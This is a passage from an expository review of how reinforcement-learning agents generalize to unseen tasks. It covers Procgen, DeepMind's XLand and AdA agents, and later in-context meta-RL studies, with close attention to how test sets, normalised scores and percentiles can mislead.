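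Agents that learn by imitating people provide further support. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing 200 levels of Maze and of Heist. Some players saw the whole level, while others saw only their immediate surroundings and had to explore. Networks that copied the second group did better on new levels, even though all the networks saw the whole level. Zisselman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the imitator's average shortfall. The part of this limit due to seeing too few levels is proportional to √(I/m), where m is the number of levels demonstrated and I measures how much the demonstrator relies on information about the particular level. Halving this part takes either four times as many levels or a demonstrator who uses a quarter as much information.

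### Results since 2020

The gap between training and test scores is smaller than it was in 2020, but it hasn't closed. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) raised the mean normalised return on new levels from 0.42 to 0.64, using the easy setting and 200 training levels. Their agent saw the last 16 frames rather than only the latest, and its network was larger and could process them as a sequence. They argue that many of the games are partially observable, so a single frame often isn't enough, but Cobbe and colleagues had found that memory made little difference in the standard games. Jesson and Jiang's result doesn't show that memory was responsible, because they changed several things at once and a smaller version of their network did not help PPO.

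Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, raised the image resolution to as much as 112 by 112 pixels without changing the levels or rules. The usual network gained little from this. A variant that averages its visual features over the whole picture reached 0.674 on new levels, compared with 0.527 for the usual network at its best. The largest gains were in games with small moving objects, such as Dodgeball and StarPilot, so some of the earlier failures on new levels probably occurred because the agents couldn't see the objects clearly enough. The agents still scored about 0.9 on their 200 training levels. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results. By that measure, Jesson and Jiang had already reached 0.70 on new levels. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic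 Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also changed the network and stabilised its training, improving test scores by 52% over an earlier agent of the same type.

A standard agent can still have a large gap between training and test levels, as in the game Heist. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 Heist levels for 25 million steps. The agents then solved 69% of the training levels and 30% of the new ones, while random play solved 35% and 32%. The agents had clearly learned something about the training levels, but it didn't measurably help them on new ones. Keshari therefore recommends reporting the score of random play next to every Procgen result.

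### What a mean score hides

Averages over games can hide a failure like the one in Heist, especially if the average is an interquartile mean. With 16 games and five training runs for each, the interquartile mean discards the 20 lowest results. If four games were already the worst, agents could score zero in all four without changing the mean.

Averages over the levels of one game can also hide a systematic failure, as in the earlier example of mazes with distant exits. In Maze's hard setting, every maze size is equally common, so an agent that solves all mazes up to 21 × 21 but none larger still succeeds about 83% of the time. In games with graded rewards, such as BigFish, a middling average score may come from an agent that gets halfway through every level or from one that completes half the levels and dies immediately in the rest.

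Trumpp and colleagues test their agents on 2,500 attempts, each on a new level. Because each level is played only once, a success rate of 83% for an agent that chooses its actions partly at random may mean that it has an 83% chance on every level, or that it always solves 83% of the levels and never solves the rest. Under a theory that requires near-optimal success in every case, the first agent would qualify with a failure rate δ of 0.17, while the second would not qualify for any δ below 1. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the agent repeatedly on the same levels.

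It isn't always clear which policy a score belongs to, either. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which test on held-out levels. Six of the eleven report a running average collected during training, so the figure mixes results from several successive versions of the policy.

The normalised return also doesn't measure regret, because it uses the same R_max for every level of a game. In StarPilot, R_max is the average score of a PPO agent trained for 8 billion steps, so an agent can match it and still fall well short of the best possible score on some levels. Conversely, an agent loses points for failing a level that nobody could complete. Cobbe and colleagues believe that over 99% of levels in each game are solvable, but the generators don't guarantee it.

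## XLand: testing one agent on thousands of unseen games

A Procgen agent plays one game with a fixed goal. XLand, a simulated 3D environment from DeepMind, varies both the goals and the surroundings, and a single agent has to handle all of them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports testing such an agent on thousands of games it had never played in training. The agent receives its goal as part of its input, so researchers can give it a new one without retraining it. XLand therefore matches the theories that define competence over a set of goals more closely than Procgen does.

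### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the co-players, meaning everyone except the agent under test. With n players, a task is

x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ))

where the agent is player 1. All the players' goals together make up the game. To the agent, the co-players are part of the environment, like the physics, so the same game in the same world can be easy with one co-player and very hard with another.

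The world w is the starting state of the game. A generator fills a rectangular grid with floor tiles at up to six heights and adds ramps between levels, following rules about which tiles can go next to each other. It then places the players and the objects, which are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs colored black, purple or yellow. Every player has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds, while the tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position.

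The agent sees a first-person image of 96 by 72 pixels. It can move, turn, look up and down, grab objects and use its gadget, which gives 2,100 possible actions at each step. An attempt lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time. The agent is given its own goal but not those of its co-players. It receives no signal when it earns a reward, so it has to work out from the images whether it has succeeded.

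Goals consist of predicates, which are statements about the current state that are either true or false. There are four relations: near (within a metre), on (touching a floor of a certain colour), see and hold. Applying them to nine objects, five floor colours, the agent and its opponents gives 212 predicates, and a goal can also include the negation of any of them. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal, for example:

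(I hold the purple sphere AND I am near the yellow cube) OR (the black pyramid is on the orange floor)

The agent earns a reward of 1 on every step where at least one option is completely true, so its return lies between 0 and 900. Hide-and-seek needs only one predicate per player. The seeker's goal is "I see the opponent", and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me".

A goal refers only to the current state, so it can't specify a sequence, such as "touch the orange floor and then the blue one". Reaching the goal may still take several steps in the right order. In the example above, the agent might have to find the pyramid, pick it up, find a ramp and carry the pyramid to the orange floor.

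Stooke and colleagues estimate the number of possible layouts by counting a subset that is easy to analyse. In a world of 9 by 9 tiles, they take every other tile in each direction, 25 in all, and give each one of six heights, which can be done in 6²⁵ (about 2.8 × 10¹⁹) ways. In a random sample of 200,000 of these arrangements, about 0.07% allowed a player to get from any of the 25 tiles to any other, and each of those corresponds to at least one complete layout. That makes more than 10¹⁶ layouts, not counting the placement of objects. There are more than 10¹⁸ goals with three options of three predicates each, and pairs of such goals make more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

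Large totals like these don't guarantee variety. "Hold the yellow sphere" and "hold the purple sphere" count as separate goals, although Stooke and colleagues expect colour to make almost no difference to difficulty.

### Which games count as unseen

DeepMind divided its tasks into three sets. The agent learned from the training set, and the researchers used the validation set to steer the training and kept the test set for the final results.

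Stooke and colleagues describe the separation between these sets in two ways. In the main text, they write that the validation set excludes all games and worlds "within a certain distance" of the test set, and that training tasks have no collisions with either set. In the appendix, they describe a rule based on exact matches and mention no minimum distance. They made a collection of games, no two of which were the same even after swapping object colours, and divided it between validation and test. During training, they rejected any new game that matched one in the collection, again allowing for swapped colours, and any world that matched a validation or test world.

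The two rules allow different degrees of similarity. Stooke and colleagues measure the distance between two goals as the share of all true/false combinations of predicates for which one goal gives a reward and the other doesn't. A minimum distance between training and test games would mean that each test game gives different rewards from every training game in a fair number of situations. The matching rule requires only one different predicate. If a test game included the goal "I hold the purple sphere and I am near the yellow cube", the agent could have trained on the same game with a pyramid in place of the cube.

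Both rules apply to whole games, so the agent may have had the same goal in training, with a co-player who had a different goal. For example, Stooke and colleagues withheld hide-and-seek, but the agent trained on games in which it had to see the other player and that player had a goal other than hiding. Training and testing also use the same predicates, so an unseen game in XLand is a new combination of familiar parts.

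### The test tasks

The test set contains 1,678 pairs of a game and a world. The agent plays each pair with seven different co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. One co-player never moves, another acts at random, and the other five are agents that DeepMind had trained earlier on simpler versions of the tasks. Of these seven, the agent had played with only the first two during training.

The games have two or three players and at most three options per goal, with at most three predicates in each option. Stooke and colleagues didn't draw them purely at random, because random goals almost never produce a fully competitive game. They defined competitiveness by listing all combinations of true and false predicates, keeping those in which at least one player earns a reward, and taking the share in which another player earns nothing. Hide-and-seek has a competitiveness of 1, and a game in which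 both players have the same goal has 0. If one player has to hold the yellow sphere and the other be near the yellow pyramid, three of the four combinations reward somebody and one of these rewards both, so the competitiveness is ⅔. The measure depends on the logic of the goals and not on physical interference, so this game scores ⅔ even though both players could succeed at the same time without getting in each other's way.

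A second measure, balance, is high if recolouring the objects in the goals could make the players' interests coincide, which suggests that no player has a harder goal than the others. The generator makes small changes to the goals until the game is close to the intended levels of competitiveness and balance. The test set has equal numbers of games at each combination of these levels, and the games within each combination are divided equally among different numbers of options and predicates. Stooke and colleagues also removed games in which the agent's goal is always or never satisfied.

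Most of the worlds came from a separate process in which an agent learned to find a single object. The generator repeatedly altered the worlds and kept a new one only if the agent found the object in at least one of 100 attempts but in fewer than half. As the agent improved, the worlds that met this test became harder to navigate. Sampling evenly from all stages of the process gave a mixture of simple and complicated worlds.

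An evenly spread test set prevents the most common kind of game from dominating the results, but a figure such as "90% of games" then refers to a mix of games the researchers designed. With more competitive games or fewer complicated worlds, the same agent's percentages would have been different.

The researchers also wrote 42 probe tasks by hand and excluded them from training. Some are versions of familiar games, including capture the flag and king of the hill. Others test a particular ability, such as remembering which of two paths leads to a cube that is no longer visible. Many are of a kind the generator would very rarely or never produce.

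### One score, three quantifiers

Altair's template leaves open how to condense an agent's results in many environments into one number. Stooke and colleagues decided not to use a single number. An average can hide complete failure on a small group of tasks, and the worst result is useless if even one task is impossible, because every agent then scores zero. They use a series of percentiles instead, calculated in three steps:

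perf(π, g) = minimum over co-players of the average return of π over worlds

score(π, g) = perf(π, g) / norm(g)

perc(π, k) = the k-th percentile of score(π, g) over goals, for k = 0, 1, …, 50

Here π is the agent's policy, g is its goal, and norm(g) is a reference value for that goal. The minimum is over the co-players' policies and goals.

Suppose the goal is to hold the purple sphere, and there are two worlds and two co-players. The agent has these returns:

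| Co-player | World A | World B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 800 | 400 | 600 |
| Chases the sphere | 500 | 0 | 250 |

The lower average is 250. If the reference value is 500, the agent's normalised score for this goal is 0.5. The agent never gets hold of the sphere when it faces the chaser in world B, but the score doesn't show this because the formula averages over worlds before it takes the minimum.

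The next step is to rank the goals by score. If the 10th percentile is 0.5, the agent scores at least 0.5 on 90% of the goals. On each of those goals, its average result over worlds is at least half of the reference value against every co-player in the set. The 0th percentile is the agent's score on its worst goal.

An agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at all 51 percentiles, from the 0th to the 50th, and strictly higher at one or more, so many pairs of agents cannot be ranked. Stopping at the 50th percentile favours breadth. An agent that plays 40% of the games perfectly and earns nothing in the rest has a zero at every percentile up to 50, so it ranks below an agent with a modest score in every game.

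Participation, the share of tasks on which the agent earns any reward, is a much weaker standard, because a task counts even if the agent succeeds on only one of 900 steps.

### Why the median can exceed 100%

Stooke and colleagues set norm(g) to the best result that a collection of trained agents can achieve for the goal. Ideally, norm(g) would be the best possible result, so that the normalised score would show how close the agent came to it, but nobody knows that result for most XLand goals.

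The reference value has to allow for mixtures of agents, as the hand-written game XRPS shows. In this version of rock-paper-scissors, a player earns a reward for holding a sphere unless the opponent is holding one that counters it. Purple counters yellow, black counters purple, and yellow counters black. A policy that always goes for the yellow sphere has a worst-case return of zero, because it earns nothing against an opponent that holds the purple one. Choosing a colour at random earns some reward against any fixed choice by the opponent. The reference value is therefore the worst-case return of the best random mixture of the available agents, known in game theory as the value of a Nash equilibrium.

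On the validation set, the collection grows during training, and the reference values rise as better agents join it. The test set always uses the same seven policies that act as co-players. A test score of 100% means the agent does as well as the best mixture of those seven, two of which stand still or move at random.

The final agent's median score was 112%. No agent can exceed the best possible return, so the reference value must be lower than that for at least half of the goals. We can't tell from the score how much lower. Returns of 112 and 672 both score 112% if the reference values are 100 and 600 respectively, but in the first case the agent might still be missing hundreds of steps of reward. An agent can therefore have a normalised score of 100% and still have large regret.

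The same problem affects comparisons between different types of game. The agent had higher normalised scores in more competitive games, in games with more predicates, and in games where the players had to change more things before earning a reward. Stooke and colleagues interpret this as showing that the agent improved most over the seven earlier policies in these games. But the earlier policies may have been worse at these games, so the scores don't show that the agent played them better in absolute terms than the easier ones.

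### How the agent trained

The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its training tasks change with its performance. Before the agent trains on a new task, it and a policy that acts at random each play the task ten times. The task is used for training if the random policy does badly and the agent usually beats it by some margin but rarely does very well. In one example from Stooke and colleagues, the agent must beat the random policy by more than 2 steps of reward in all ten attempts. In another, it must never earn more than 450.

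The right thresholds may change as training goes on, so the researchers use population-based training, in which each agent in a population has its own thresholds. Every 100 million steps, they compare agents by their 10th, 20th and 50th percentile scores on the validation set. If one agent is at least as good as another on all three and more than 1% better overall, its network and thresholds replace those of the weaker agent, with small random changes to the thresholds. Because the validation scores influence which agents are copied, they can't serve as an independent test.

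DeepMind trained five generations of agents in this way. From the second generation on, new agents spent their first 4 billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. In the first two generations, an agent that had achieved its goal earned its next reward for undoing it, then for achieving it again, and so on. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that is already succeeding has good reason to leave everything alone, so it learns little about how to change its surroundings. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward.

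The neural network also fits the structure of XLand's goals, each of which is a list of alternative options. Its memory processes the images without access to the goal. A separate goal-attention module then combines the contents of memory with the goal. It estimates the return from the whole goal and from each option, and shifts its attention towards an option if that option's estimated return is higher. During training, the network also learned to predict which of the goal's predicates were currently true. So the agent didn't have to learn the structure of goals from experience alone, and part of its success with new combinations may come from this design.

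Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, the full method reached 84% participation, while agents with neither the task filter nor the alternating reward learned nothing useful. In a later experiment, they compared the 10th percentile scores of agents trained for 20 billion steps. Without population-based training, the best agent's score was about 20% lower. Replacing the goal-attention module as well reduced it by about another 30%. Removing only the task filter reduced it by about 65%, so the choice of training tasks mattered more than the goal-attention module.

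According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, combined into 3.4 million tasks. Each agent took 200 billion steps, a thousand times as many as in the main Procgen experiment, and attempted each task about 65 times on average.

Procgen's training and test levels come from the same distribution. In XLand the two distributions differ because the filter removes training tasks that are currently too easy or too hard for the agent, but not test tasks. The test therefore includes kinds of games that the agent may seldom have practised, although the same generator produces the worlds and goals for both training and testing.

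### Results on unseen games

The agents improved as follows on the test set:

| Best agent after | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

After two generations, the agent earned some reward on almost as many tasks as the final agent. But its 10th percentile score was only 23%, so it did much worse than the reference policies on at least a tenth of the goals. Later generations mainly made the agent more competent at tasks where it already earned some reward, and added few new ones. Stooke and colleagues say that even a human couldn't complete the 5% of tasks on which the final agent earned no reward, and that it earned some reward on all the others. As with the held-out mazes, these scores are good evidence against memorising.

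On the 42 probe tasks, the final agent's average return was 585. No policy can earn more than 900, so the agent achieved at least 65% of the best possible average. The true figure must be higher, because even a perfect player usually needs time to reach the objects. Unlike the percentile scores, this comparison with the optimum doesn't depend on how good other agents are. The agent's returns varied widely across tasks, and it earned nothing in six of them and averaged about 680 in the other 36.

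An agent can participate in a task without doing it well, as a task called Stop Rolling shows. The agent earns a reward whenever a sphere on a slope is neither touching the floor at the bottom nor in the agent's grip. The best fourth-generation agent participated by lifting the sphere and dropping it, which earned a reward only while the sphere was falling. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and tried to block it with its body, and it often pinned the sphere against a wall for the rest of the attempt.

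In a variant of XRPS, the co-player always goes for the yellow sphere, which the agent could counter by holding the purple one. The final agent instead stole the yellow sphere from the co-player and kept it. It earned a reward, but it never deliberately went for the purple sphere, so its success isn't evidence that it had worked out which colour counters which.

Stooke and colleagues examined hide-and-seek in more detail. They saved 13 versions of the fifth-generation agent at regular intervals during training and had each version play itself and all the others in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, even though none had trained on hide-and-seek or against any of the others. Practice at other games evidently improved their play in this one. However, the seeker's goal was familiar from training, and the new element was an opponent trying to hide.

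Some of the most striking behaviour comes from single demonstrations. In one, the agent has to place a black and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It rearranges the cubes for most of a minute and stops when the arrangement is right, although it receives no signal of success. In another, it has to reach a pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp, a situation it never met in training. It throws objects around until a slab lands against the edge, freezes the slab and walks up it. *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, a post on an online forum, questions whether such examples were cherry-picked, because the agent got no reward in a probe task that also required it to use objects to climb to a higher floor. The video shows that the agent sometimes builds a ramp, but not how often it would succeed.

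Rohin Shah, in *Building agents that know how to experiment*, attributes the agent's success to the variety of its training. Shah's rule of thumb is that an agent will cope with new values of some feature, such as the colour of a target, if and only if that feature varied a lot during training. XLand varied both worlds and goals, so the agent handles new worlds and new goals of a similar type. Shah contrasts this with an earlier hide-and-seek project, whose agents always had the same objective in less varied worlds and didn't adapt quickly when they trained on other tasks.

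Shah therefore argues that the XLand agent learned general strategies for a specific class of games, rather than for solving problems in general. He predicts that it would fail in environments that don't closely resemble XLand, and at goals that its predicates can't express, such as "move all the pyramids near each other". The held-out tasks can't test either prediction, because they all take place in XLand and use the same predicates. One reader agreed with Shah but pointed out how far the field had come since 2017, when it was impressive to train one agent to play ten games, even with a noticeable drop in performance.

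### Changing the goal during an attempt

In training, the agent's goal stayed the same throughout each attempt. To see what would happen if it changed, Stooke and colleagues took 500 test tasks with the simplest possible goals, consisting of a single predicate, and made the co-players stand still. They extended each attempt from 900 to 1,350 steps, changed the goal after the first 450, and measured the agent's performance over the remaining 900.

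For comparison, they repeated the experiment but erased the agent's memory when the goal changed, as if it were starting afresh with the second goal. The agent scored almost exactly the same in both versions. It therefore doesn't stay committed to an old goal when it receives a new one. Staying committed would be a serious weakness in an agent that is supposed to be competent across many goals.

The network's design makes this result less surprising. Its memory never contains the goal, so there is no old goal to forget, and Stooke and colleagues suggest this may be why the agent adapts so easily. The test also leaves out longer goals and active opponents.

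By the time the goal changed, the agent had spent a minute in the world and might have seen the object it now needed. Remembering where things were should have given it an advantage over the version without a memory of that minute, but no clear advantage appeared. The agent may not have remembered anything useful, or the goals may have been so easy to reach that a head start made little difference over 900 steps.

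### What further training adds

Stooke and colleagues also fine-tuned the agent, which means that they continued to train its network on a new task. They chose a number of the probe tasks and gave the agent 100 million more steps on each, or about half an hour of training. They compared the result with the agent's zero-shot performance and with a new network that trained on the same task from scratch for the same number of steps. The figures are percentages of the maximum of 900:

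| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9% |
| Zero-shot | 39% |
| Fine-tuned | 77% |

On most of these tasks, the network trained from scratch never earned a reward. The fine-tuned agent improved on its zero-shot return in every case. In one task, the agent has to lead a co-player, which follows it around, to a floor of a certain colour. The agent earned no reward on this task before fine-tuning but succeeded consistently afterwards.

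Fine-tuning provides information about the zero-shot agent that the normalised scores can't, even though it isn't a zero-shot test. It reached an average return of 77%, so the best possible average is at least that high. The zero-shot agent therefore achieved at most about half of what was possible on these tasks, and its average regret was at least 38% of the maximum, or about 340 steps of reward per attempt. These tasks were harder than the full set of 42, on which the agent averaged 65%, so its regret elsewhere may well be smaller.

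## AdA: an agent that adapts during the test

Half an hour of further training on a probe task roughly doubled the XLand agent's average return, but that training changed the network's weights. DeepMind's next agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), gets better at a new task while its weights stay fixed, because it remembers what happened in its earlier attempts. This is in-context reinforcement learning, in which, according to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent takes its history in the new task as an extra input and performs better as that history grows. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained AdA in a new version of XLand, where an agent often has to discover the rules by trial and error.

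### Rules that differ from task to task

In the original XLand, objects behave the same way in every task. XLand 2.0 adds production rules, each of which consists of a condition and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it vanish and the listed ones appear, for example:

near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube

In one task, a player who carries the yellow sphere to the black cube loses both and gets a purple cube, but the same move might do nothing in another task. The dynamics therefore vary between tasks, as do the layout and the goal.

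The goals are simpler than before, each a single predicate or its negation with no "and" or "or". The difficulty comes from the rules. For a single-player task, the generator picks a goal such as "hold the black cube" and adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to create the necessary objects. It also adds as many as ten distractor objects, and dead-end rules that can use up something the player needs. With a chain of four rules, the player has to do five things in order, although the goal has a depth of only 1. The agent may have to discover this sequence, whereas in the theorem about agents that achieve every goal up to a given depth, it reads the sequence as part of its goal.

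That depends on how much the generator hides, which it sets at random. It can hide a whole rule, so that the agent sees only that the rule exists. It can hide one object wherever it appears in the rules. Or it can hide the relation, so that the agent sees which two objects matter but not whether they have to touch, for instance. Even with tight limits on the numbers of objects and rules, there are at least 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

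### Trials, episodes and three kinds of success

A trial is one attempt at a task and lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. An episode is a series of k trials at the same task. After each trial, the world returns to its starting state, except that the agent may face a different direction. The agent's memory carries over to the next trial and is cleared only at the end of the episode. (Some researchers use the two words the other way round.)

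AdA's input includes the reward from the previous step, the time left and the number of trials left. The 2021 agent never received its rewards as input, although Stooke and colleagues found that its network distinguished rewarding states from others. AdA doesn't have to infer its rewards, but something in its environment must supply them during the test.

One of the hand-written probe tasks shows why a score from a single trial needs careful interpretation. Holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, but the agent doesn't know which one. It has ten seconds, enough to reach only one sphere. In the first trial it can only guess, with a one-in-three chance of success. If it remembers the result, its chance rises to two in three in the second trial, and it can succeed every time from the third trial on.

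The zero-shot score is the agent's performance in an episode with only one trial. In this task, even a perfect learner averages a third.

Other tasks leave time for exploration within a trial. In Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates it, and another destroys the ingredients. AdA tries combinations of objects and sometimes finds the right one before time runs out. Such a success counts towards the zero-shot score, as it did when the 2021 agent reshuffled cubes until they were in the right places.

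Improvement across trials is how much the agent's score on the last trial rises as it gets more trials. The reset between trials removes all traces of earlier experiments from the world, so the agent can benefit from them only by remembering them.

AdA doesn't seem to sacrifice reward in the first trial to gather information for later ones. Its first-trial scores were almost identical in episodes of one trial and of eight, although its input included the number of trials remaining. Bauer and colleagues suggest that extra exploration may not be useful in these tasks, or that their training may have discouraged it by rewarding success in every trial and discounting later rewards.

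### How AdA trained

AdA trained on episodes of one to six trials at the same task, so reinforcement learning favoured networks that used the early trials to do better in the later ones. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn.

AdA's memory is a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and covers about 1,800 steps, or six trials of the maximum length. A plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into a state of fixed size, couldn't adapt in these tasks. Giving it access to stored past states closed most of the performance gap with the Transformer.

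The learning algorithm, Muesli, also trains the network to predict rewards, future returns and its own choice of actions up to four steps ahead. AdA has a predictive model by design, so finding one inside it would be weak evidence that agents must develop such models to succeed.

Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of selecting tasks at the edge of its ability. The first, a filter like the one used for the 2021 agent, compares AdA with a policy that does nothing. The second, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret and returns to them repeatedly. Because the true regret is unknown, they estimated it from the errors in AdA's predictions of its future reward in the last trial. Both methods worked much better than choosing tasks at random, and prioritised replay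 worked better than the filter, particularly when the agent had many trials.

Finally, like the later XLand agents, AdA began by partly imitating an agent that had already trained, though its teacher was smaller. Without this step, called distillation, the largest network did much worse than one less than a tenth of its size.

### Results on unseen tasks

The main test set has 1,000 tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, in new worlds. Bauer and colleagues rejected any test game whose goal and production rules both matched those of a training game. A test game may still share its goal with a training game, as in the first XLand, and here it may also share most of that game's rules. The researchers also wrote 30 single-player and 28 two-player probe tasks.

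AdA's score on a task is its reward in the last trial divided by the best last-trial reward of a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. This score has the same weakness as the reference values in XLand, because the fine-tuned copy may itself play a task badly.

AdA improved on over 80% of the test tasks when given more trials. The second trial brought the largest gain, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as in training. A separate agent for cooperative two-player tasks improved on almost 90% of its test set. AdA's zero-shot scores matched those of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt didn't make its first attempts worse.

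The improvement stopped after 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues trained an agent on up to 24 trials, it kept improving for over half an hour, especially with a memory four times as long. The benefit of a longer memory suggests the agent does more than repeat or vary what it did in the previous trial.

In another experiment, a fine-tuned teacher controlled AdA's body for the first trial, and AdA then took over. This helps show whether a failure is due to missing information or missing skill. Two tasks had the same layout, but the target was a black cube on the left in one and a yellow cube on the right in the other. AdA was worse at finding the yellow cube, apparently because of a bias from training, and a demonstration helped it overcome this. When a solution used three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them. Human demonstrations in six tasks didn't enable AdA to do anything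 it couldn't do before.

A hundred people also played the 30 single-player probe tasks, after 23 practice tasks. Each person played each task with only one setting for the number of trials, because people can't clear their memories between episodes. Their median score rose with the number of trials, as AdA's did, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. The scores themselves are harder to compare because the players reported lag, which may have held them back. Bauer and colleagues therefore also published a version that measures each side against its own best result, so that it compares only the rate of improvement. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, such as Spacer Tool, which requires pushing one object with another, and AdA solved a fiddly assembly task that people couldn't. "Human timescale" refers only to the time spent on the new task, and before the test AdA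 had trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play.

### A larger pool of training tasks

Bauer and colleagues also tested whether a larger pool of training tasks makes an agent better at new ones. The generator produced two pools in advance:

| Pool | Worlds | Games | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

They trained two agents on each pool, one with 23 million Transformer parameters and one with 75 million. All four trained for 25 billion steps with the same memory length, task filter and teacher, which had trained on the small pool.

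At both network sizes, the agent trained on the large pool had higher median scores on the test set. The gain was greater at the 20th percentile, so a larger pool helped most with the tasks where the agents were weakest. The larger network also gained more than the smaller one, which Bauer and colleagues take as a sign that large networks overfit more easily to a small pool.

The agents practised only a small fraction of the tasks in either pool, whether it held 200 million or 25 billion. Each task that passes the filter runs for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps are enough for at most about 11 million tasks, under 6% of the small pool. The agents trained on the large pool probably practised about as many tasks as the others, but met each world and game far less often. If tasks came up equally often, a given world would appear 12.5 times as often in training on the small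 pool, and a given game ten times as often. The improvement is therefore better evidence for the value of varied worlds and games than for that of a high task count.

A further experiment supports this reading. One set of agents trained in a single empty room with 5,000 different arrangements of objects, instead of in the 4,000 worlds. The number of tasks was about the same. Enlarging the Transformer beyond 42 million parameters made these agents worse, while agents trained in the 4,000 worlds kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size tested. This evidence is weaker because the two sets of agents had different teachers and test tasks.

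In both comparisons, the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the higher scores don't show that a larger pool would help with tasks the generator can't produce.

### Later experiments with random worlds

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, argue that generators of mazes and arcade games vary mostly superficial features. Their own generator, AnyMDP, makes small abstract environments in which the effects of actions and the rewards are both random. They trained networks to predict the best action from a history of play, using the same amount of data each time but drawing it from different numbers of tasks. The gain in the table is the percentage by which a network's error fell as it saw more of a new task:

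| Training tasks | Best gain on unseen tasks | Steps needed for a gain of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | Never reached |
| 1,000 | 38.0% | Never reached |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.8% | 5,100 |

The network trained on 100 tasks needed only 880 steps to reach 80% on those tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, a network with few training tasks memorises them and uses the history to recognise which one it is in. With enough tasks, memorising becomes impractical, so the network has to learn each new task from the evidence, which takes longer. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) similarly concludes that networks that predict how an environment will respond need both varied training and a long history to learn a new environment.

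These results are consistent with Bauer and colleagues' finding that variety helps on unseen tasks. But increasing the number of tasks from 10,000 to 128,000 barely raised the best gain and made adaptation about 30% slower, whereas AdA's larger pool raised scores without giving the agent more trials.

The choice of generator also mattered. Wang and colleagues trained one agent on AnyMDP and another on tasks from an older generator of random environments, then tested both on standard problems that neither had seen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the best policy 100%, the AnyMDP agent scored 100% at walking along a cliff edge, compared with 63% for the other agent, and 79.5% at crossing a slippery frozen lake, compared with 31.3%. However, the researchers had to adjust the rewards of such problems to suit the AnyMDP agent.

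A stricter test withholds entire games. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained language models on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, with three attempts at each instance. On two games absent from this training, Maze and Mastermind, a 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, OpenAI's much stronger general model. However, Mastermind is quite similar to Wordle, since both involve working out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses, and the models' earlier training data may have described all of these games. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), more varied training environments also improved test results, but every method compared still had difficulty with entirely new environments.

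Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* that random dynamics don't guarantee that an agent has to infer anything. In one of their grid worlds, a hidden wind pushes the agent in a direction that changes between episodes. They calculated how much knowing the wind would improve a prediction of the next step. The improvement was 0.871 on their scale when averaged evenly over the grid, with every wind equally likely, but only 0.077 for agents that had moved around at random. These agents spent part of their time against walls, where the wind makes less difference, and their position already indicated the wind's direction. Moving the agent to a random place every ten steps raised the figure to 0.411. Nobody has made this calculation for XLand 2.0, but its resets should have a similar effect, because each trial starts from the same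 state whatever the hidden rules are.

### Should a competent agent have time to learn?

The theorems about robust competence mostly describe a finished policy and don't cover practice. Whether practice is allowed matters a lot when rules are hidden. In the task with three spheres, a player who knows the rule always succeeds, while a newcomer's first-trial success rate, averaged over the three possible rules, can't exceed one-third. Even the best newcomer therefore has an average first-trial regret of two-thirds relative to the informed player, but zero relative to the best a newcomer can do.

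Lin and colleagues use a definition that compares the agent with an informed player but adds up the results over T trials:

regret after T trials = T × best possible return per trial − agent's expected total return

Let success with the spheres be worth 1. The ideal learner's total regret is ⅔ after one trial and 1 after two, and then stops growing. An agent that ignores earlier trials and guesses each time adds ⅔ per trial, for a total of about 8.7 after 13 trials. A robust-competence condition could therefore require the average regret per trial to approach zero as the number of trials grows.

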